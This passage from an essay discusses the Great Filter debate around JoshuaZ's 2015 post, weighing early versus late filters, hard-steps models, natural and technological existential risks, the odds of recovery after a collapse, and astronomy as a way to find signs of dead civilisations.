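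With one hard step, though, the advantage is only a factor of 2.2. The argument is therefore evidence against a long series of hard steps, but hardly any evidence against a single very improbable one, such as the origin of life. It also assumes that red dwarfs are suitable for life. Many of them flare violently when young, which may strip the air from their planets. JoshuaZ suggested another reason they might be unsuitable: planets may tend to freeze over completely and need a somewhat variable star to thaw them, and red dwarfs are too stable. JoshuaZ thought this unlikely to be the filter because Earth has come through near-snowball conditions several times. Observer selection guarantees that we live on a planet that escaped, but not that it escaped several times. If escape were very rare, most observers would live on planets that had never frozen.

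"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, makes the more general objection that multiplying together a best guess for each step hides how uncertain the guesses are. In its toy example, a galaxy has 100 billion stars and there are nine steps, each with a probability between 0 and 0.2. If we use 0.1 for every step, we expect 100 civilisations, and an empty galaxy is practically impossible. But if we draw each probability at random from its range, about a fifth of galaxies are empty. Real uncertainty about the origin of life is far wider than this, so an empty sky is not very surprising and doesn't require a late catastrophe to explain it.

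The commenter who gave the four priors had made much the same point in 2011. Our uncertainty about the early steps spans many orders of magnitude, whereas a late filter of comparable size would need about 99.9999% of civilisations to destroy themselves, whatever their history, geography or biology. To see how this difference affects the update, suppose that the early steps could cut the numbers by anywhere from 0 to 30 powers of ten, all equally likely, and the late steps by anywhere from 0 to 3. If the empty sky requires a total of at least 22, the average early filter rises from 15 powers of ten to about 25, but the average late filter rises only from 1.5 to 1.6. Applying SIA raises the late average to about 2.6, because it strongly favours the smallest early filter consistent with an empty sky. So JoshuaZ's argument for a late filter needs either SIA or a narrow range of guesses about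 biology, and the 2015 post did not justify such a narrow range.

Biologists and forum readers disagree about which early step was the hard one. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* puts the filter before the first central nervous system. A commenter on *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* favours the origin of eukaryotes, because it happened only once and required natural selection to solve a coordination problem. In the 2011 thread, one commenter cited four billion years of delays as evidence that much of the filter is behind us. Another agreed that it probably is, but replied that the long wait doesn't show this, since the technology that does most of the filtering might generally appear just before large-scale space travel.

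Statistical work on the timing of evolution gives the early filter some support. According to a letter in Inference, Earth's history roughly fits a model with two to ten hard steps. It also cites a finding by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the expected time for each step probably exceeds Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver, according to the letter, seems to accept that humans had a low chance of getting here by now, but denies that intelligent life must therefore be rare. That position is possible because, as a commenter on JoshuaZ's post had noted, one planet's history reveals little about other routes that might bypass the steps that were hard here.

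In "A reassessment of the 'hard-steps' model for the evolution of intelligent life" (2025), Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright argue that there may have been no intrinsically hard steps. Complex life may have appeared more or less when conditions on Earth allowed it, for instance when the air held enough oxygen. Some steps may look unique only because the first lineage to take them crowded out later ones, or because the other lineages that took them died out. If they are right, the early filter loses some of its best evidence, and JoshuaZ's case for a late one becomes stronger. The origin of life could still be an early filter, and it is the step we know least about. For anyone who rejects SIA, an early filter remains more likely than a late one.

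### "The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard"

The 2014 post with this title uses the visibility argument to work out where the filter is. A civilisation with AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must come before AI. If AI is easy to build, we could be close to building it, which leaves very little room for a filter between now and then. So the filter is behind us, unless AI is hard to build.

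A commenter objected to the word "easily", arguing that if there is a Great Filter, something surprising happens somewhere, so we should consider even unlikely ideas such as a mistake in our astrophysics. Another proposed a third option, in which AI is about 50 years away and species tend to die out just before they build it. Someone replied that different civilisations would discover technologies in different orders, so this explanation works only if the fatal technology comes directly before superintelligence for nearly all of them.

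Progress since 2014 has made it much harder to believe that AI is hard in the sense the post's argument requires. By late 2026, AI can do a great deal of skilled intellectual work as well as people can, and it is still improving quickly. It can't yet colonise anything, but that now looks unlikely to take long. The third option also becomes less plausible, because a filter would have less time to act. To stop 999 civilisations in 1,000 over 200 years, it would have to destroy about 3.4% of the survivors each year. To do so in ten years, it would have to destroy about half of them each year.

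The most natural reading of the 2014 post is therefore that the filter is early, unless expansion is much harder than the post's author thought. Under JoshuaZ's proviso, an early filter also means that AI makes up a larger share of the danger.

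## How did JoshuaZ weigh AI against other existential risks?

JoshuaZ gave reasons for taking some risks more seriously than others, but no probabilities and no ranking. For each threat, the 2015 post mostly considers whether it could be the Great Filter and whether astronomers could tell that it had happened elsewhere. AI stands out because JoshuaZ expected it to be visible. Most of the other threats would leave nothing that we could see from here, so the empty sky is hardly evidence against them. (JoshuaZ also had a doubt about AI that has nothing to do with astronomy, which is that an AI might soon find it too hard, computationally, to keep improving itself.)

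The last column of the table gives JoshuaZ's view of the danger to humanity.

| Threat | Could it stop nearly every civilisation? | Would telescopes show it elsewhere? | How seriously JoshuaZ took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural events | No, some would be lucky | Some, such as supernovae | Not very, though asteroids deserved more money |
| Disease | Only if it reached every isolated group | No | More than one might expect |
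| Nuclear war | Only if survivors could never rebuild | Only a gigantic explosion, seen as it happened | Seriously, because a collapse might be permanent |
| Unexpected physics | Perhaps | Depends on the accident | Unlikely, but very hard to judge |
| Climate change | Probably not | Only if planets ended up like Venus | Could end civilisation, but runaway warming is unlikely |
| Resource depletion | Probably not | No | Mainly as a cause of war or collapse |

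### Natural events

Natural disasters strike at random, which makes them poor candidates for the filter. In a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on the filter, Bostrom pointed out that even if asteroids and supervolcanoes destroyed many civilisations, some would get lucky and could colonise the universe. He thought the most likely late filters were dangers that arise from technological discovery.

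JoshuaZ agreed that natural threats were unlikely to account for much of the filter, but thought astronomers could help to protect the Earth. Most asteroid surveys concentrated on the plane in which the planets orbit, and JoshuaZ wanted them to look elsewhere too. JoshuaZ also suggested that a few wealthy people could set money aside in case a threat appeared. One commenter thought this unnecessary, because the world would quickly raise enormous sums if an impact were imminent. Another replied that money raised a week beforehand is useless if nobody has built the equipment. Warning would hardly help against a rogue planet or a wandering black hole, since the world's entire nuclear arsenal would barely change the path of either.

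JoshuaZ also dismissed supernovae, and a comment under the post estimates how often one would sterilise a given star system. The estimate assumes that the galaxy's disc has a volume of 2.6 × 10¹³ cubic light years and that one supernova every 50 years sterilises everything within 10 light years. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 4,200 cubic light years, so supernovae would sterilise about 84 cubic light years per year. At that rate, each star system would be sterilised once every 310 billion years. The comment gives three or four trillion, which is about ten times too long.

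The comment then uses a radius five times larger as an upper bound. This multiplies the volume by 125, not by about 1,000 as the comment says, so the interval falls to 2.5 billion years rather than the comment's ten billion. If we also assume that all the supernovae happen in the outer 80% of the disc, the interval is 2 billion years instead of the stated six billion.

The conclusion still holds with the larger radius, but by a much smaller margin. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so a typical planet of that age would have been hit about twice. If the hits are random, the chance of never being hit is exp(−4.5/2.5), or about one in six. That accounts for less than one of the filter's roughly 22 powers of ten. A civilisation that already exists has about a one in 250,000 chance of being hit over the next 10,000 years.

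The danger from supernovae may be much greater near the centre of the galaxy. One reply mentioned evidence that the core has a burst of star formation every few hundred million years, after which its supernova rate is at least 50 times the normal rate for the whole galaxy. The core fills less than a 500th of the galaxy's volume. One supernova a year in that space would sterilise each star system about every 12 million years, even with the smaller radius, and the bursts last for tens of millions of years. Life there might never develop far, but most of the disc would be unaffected.

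### Disasters we could not see

JoshuaZ considered pandemics a more plausible part of the filter than people might naively expect. Lorries had helped spread HIV through Africa, and farmers keep huge numbers of chickens and other animals close to cities, which helps viruses jump between species. JoshuaZ also worried separately about engineered diseases. But a disease that kills nearly everyone still leaves survivors on remote islands, and we could not detect an alien epidemic even with telescopes many orders of magnitude better than ours.

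Nuclear war is nearly as hard to observe. Future telescopes may be able to detect the artificial light of a whole civilisation around a nearby star, and a very large explosion might briefly be as bright. But the explosion would have to be several orders of magnitude larger than that of any existing bomb, and somebody would have to be looking at the time. Suppose that each of 1,000 nearby planets has exactly one such war in ten billion years. If we watched them all continuously for ten years, we would have about a one in a million chance of seeing one.

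JoshuaZ thought that warming of 10°C would probably be enough to collapse civilisation while leaving no signal that a telescope could detect. Finding many planets like Venus in the middle of their stars' habitable zones (the distances at which a planet could have liquid water) would be a reason to worry. But JoshuaZ thought it unlikely that we could make the Earth like Venus, and geological models suggested that the climate would eventually correct itself. The danger is greater for civilisations that arise late, because stars brighten with age and greenhouse gases then have more effect, but a filter has to stop almost every civilisation. Howell (2014), in *How the 'Great Filter' could affect tech advances in space*, reports that Andrew Snyder-Beattie also doubted that climate change would do this.

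### Unexpected physics, nanotechnology and aliens

JoshuaZ found physics accidents among the hardest risks to discuss because we don't know what to fear. Particle accelerators get most of the attention, but cosmic rays with far more energy constantly hit the upper atmosphere without doing harm. Very cold experiments lack this reassurance. Physicists have cooled matter to around a billionth of a degree above absolute zero, while empty space is at nearly three degrees, so such low temperatures may never have occurred naturally.

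The possible accidents would leave different traces. An artificial black hole should evaporate almost at once, but if it lasted and swallowed its planet, we might find a very dark object with the mass and orbit of a habitable planet. Strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact, could leave a planet that reflects light oddly.

A false vacuum collapse would travel at the speed of light and give no warning. JoshuaZ argued that if such collapses were easy to cause, we would not expect to find ourselves alive so late in the universe's history. Our survival alone proves little, since nobody survives a collapse to observe it. How late we live is better evidence, because if collapses were common, most observers would live earlier than we do. This argument doesn't apply to the slower kind of physics disaster, which would spread to other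 stars and be as visible as an AI.

Nanotechnology is a better candidate for a disaster that stays on one planet. A commenter argued that grey goo, or an accident that turned the Earth's surface into diamond, would not affect Mars. Such a disaster could therefore be the filter only if it happened to nearly every civilisation before they settled a second planet. A diamond planet might look strange through a good telescope, but machines that only wrecked the ecosystem might leave nothing we would recognise.

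Hostile aliens are a poor explanation for much the same reason as AI. If one civilisation were killing all the others, we would still have to explain why we can't see that one. JoshuaZ dismissed Hanson's suggestion of a single very early species that keeps the universe looking natural, because it relies on faster-than-light travel. JoshuaZ also objected to the idea that aliens have a rule against contacting younger civilisations, because species with radically different ethics would all have to agree to it, and it would explain the lack of contact but not the untouched stars.

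Readers suggested a few more candidates for the Filter, including space junk, which could make low orbits unusable and so trap a civilisation on its planet. Someone pointed out in reply that air resistance brings down most debris in low orbit within decades, so a civilisation could wait, and that every species would have to be equally reckless for space junk to be the Filter.

### Could a collapse be permanent?

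JoshuaZ's main worry about nuclear war was that the survivors might not be able to rebuild. In LessWrong comments written before the 2015 post, JoshuaZ argued that we had used up the easy fossil fuels to reach our present level of technology, and that a society starting again might not get there without them. Any event that pushed technology much below the level of 1900 would then be about as bad as an existential risk, because something else, such as a large asteroid, would eventually wipe us out.

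One reader replied that future civilisations would have twentieth-century physics textbooks. JoshuaZ granted that these would make some experiments unnecessary, but thought engineering was the harder part, because people who know how to build things do not write everything down. China had struggled for decades to make high-performance jet engines, and the Soviet Union had struggled with microchips, although both had plenty of textbooks and trained engineers. A small, poor society would also lack the economies of scale that make things like solar panels affordable.

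Another commenter objected to the definition, arguing that an existential risk has to cause extinction by itself. If a war left us unable to deflect an asteroid, the commenter said, the existential risk would be the asteroid, and counting the war as well would lead to counting poverty. JoshuaZ accepted that the term could become too broad, and had recently argued with somebody who wanted to include religious fanaticism. But JoshuaZ replied that if a nuclear war killed all but ten people, and those ten starved, hardly anybody would say that famine had caused our extinction.

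JoshuaZ also cited Bostrom, who discusses exhausted resources as a possible obstacle to recovery. JoshuaZ is right about the definition, because Bostrom's term does not require extinction. A permanent collapse counts even if no asteroid ever arrives. Whether the collapse would be permanent is still an open question.

Later disasters matter only if the survivors take a very long time to rebuild. At JoshuaZ's figure of roughly one big asteroid every hundred million years, a society that needs 10,000 years to rebuild has about one chance in 10,000 of being hit before it recovers. If it needs a million years, the chance is about 1%.

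The same commenter argued that the world still has huge deposits of coal, oil and gas, as well as wind, water, sunlight and uranium, and that JoshuaZ had fallen for political propaganda about shortages. JoshuaZ replied that survivors would need advanced technology to reach the remaining fuel and would get less net energy from it, so the amount left was not the issue. A society spends 5% of a fuel's energy on extracting more if the fuel yields 20 units for each unit spent, but half if it yields only two.

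In a separate exchange, the researcher Carl Shulman made a fuller case for recovery. Metals are easier to get from ruined cities than from the ground. Survivors could replace much of the fossil fuel with biomass, hydropower and greater efficiency, and in many catastrophes they would keep much of our knowledge. They would also have plenty of time and could keep improving crops and animals. Shulman said most experts expected recovery.

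JoshuaZ asked which experts these were, since Bostrom had reached no detailed conclusion and nobody else seemed to have written about it. JoshuaZ agreed about metals, particularly aluminium, which is hard to refine but easy to reuse. JoshuaZ disagreed about energy, arguing that hydropower works only in some places, electric grids are difficult to run, and biomass holds less energy than coal and can't easily power trains or aircraft. The point about trains is wrong, because American railways burned wood for decades. Some coal also remains close to the surface in places such as Wyoming. Rebuilding would probably be slower without easily accessible fuels, but JoshuaZ did not show that it would be impossible.

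### Later work on recovery

Later work has mostly supported Shulman on survival. If a catastrophe killed 99% of humanity, about 80 million people would remain, far more than needed to avoid dying out from inbreeding. Even after a severe nuclear winter combined with biological weapons, some survivors could probably live on stored food until they learned to farm and fish. A return to industry is less certain. The industrial revolution has happened only once, and it may have depended on historical accidents that would not recur.

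More recently, Arepo (2025) argued in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* that each civilisation inevitably uses up the most accessible resources, so even a disaster that falls short of extinction might greatly reduce the chance of a flourishing future. A commenter replied that used-up resources mainly make it harder to recover, and that people can reach the less accessible resources again once they have rebuilt the technology to do so.

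Suppose we have an 80% chance of flourishing if no collapse happens, and that after a collapse we have a 90% chance of recovering and then a 60% chance of flourishing. Multiplying the last two gives a 54% chance of flourishing after a collapse. The collapse lowers our chance by 26 percentage points, about a third of the reduction from extinction. On these numbers, collapses are the bigger problem if they are more than three times as likely as extinction. *Irrecoverable collapse* makes a similar comparison for collapses with no recovery at all, and gives our one-time supply of easy fossil fuels as a reason to take them seriously.

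The size of the nuclear danger depends heavily on these indirect effects. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argues that people overestimate the chance that nuclear war would cause extinction. One commenter agreed that it is not much of a direct extinction risk, and thought that concern for future generations favours work on AI and, to a lesser extent, biological threats. But they added that a war could wreck international cooperation, damage liberal democracy and lead to the release of biological weapons. JoshuaZ had made a similar argument, but about coal rather than politics and weapons.

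In 2015, JoshuaZ still thought that running short of resources could contribute to collapse, war or riskier experiments. But he considered it unlikely to be the Great Filter, because small changes in human behaviour in the 1970s would have greatly reduced the problem, and some other civilisations would presumably have made similar changes. This is consistent with the earlier comments, since if depletion gave every civilisation a 10% chance of being trapped for good, it would be a terrible risk for us, but nine in ten would escape.

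### Learning from failed civilisations

JoshuaZ's main proposal was to spend more on astronomy. Humanity seems to have arrived fairly late, so if earlier civilisations destroyed themselves, we might be able to see what they did wrong and avoid it. Hanson had also called for searching for extraterrestrials, including through astronomy, and warned that evidence of them would probably be bad news, though valuable.

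This would require telescopes that can study the atmospheres of small planets. With a 15-metre mirror, LUVOIR, a space telescope that NASA considered building, could have examined about 60 rocky planets in habitable zones. HabEx, a rival design with a 4-metre mirror, could have examined about 10.

Astronomers' chance of finding signs of a dead civilisation depends mostly on how long those signs last. Suppose, very generously, that all 60 planets once had a civilisation that destroyed itself at a random time in the last five billion years. If the signs fade after 10,000 years, the chance of finding any is about one in 8,000. If they last a billion years, we should expect to find about 12. Astronomers would therefore be much more likely to notice a planet that a civilisation had permanently transformed than one where a war or an epidemic had killed everyone. They would also have to rule out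 natural causes, since Venus reached its present state naturally.

JoshuaZ recognised that many possible filters would leave no evidence we could detect without far better instruments, and was unsure whether astronomy was a better use of money than other ways of reducing existential risk. Astronomy probably isn't the better use if reducing the risk is the only purpose. But astronomers want large telescopes anyway, and checking their data for signs of dead civilisations would add little to the cost.
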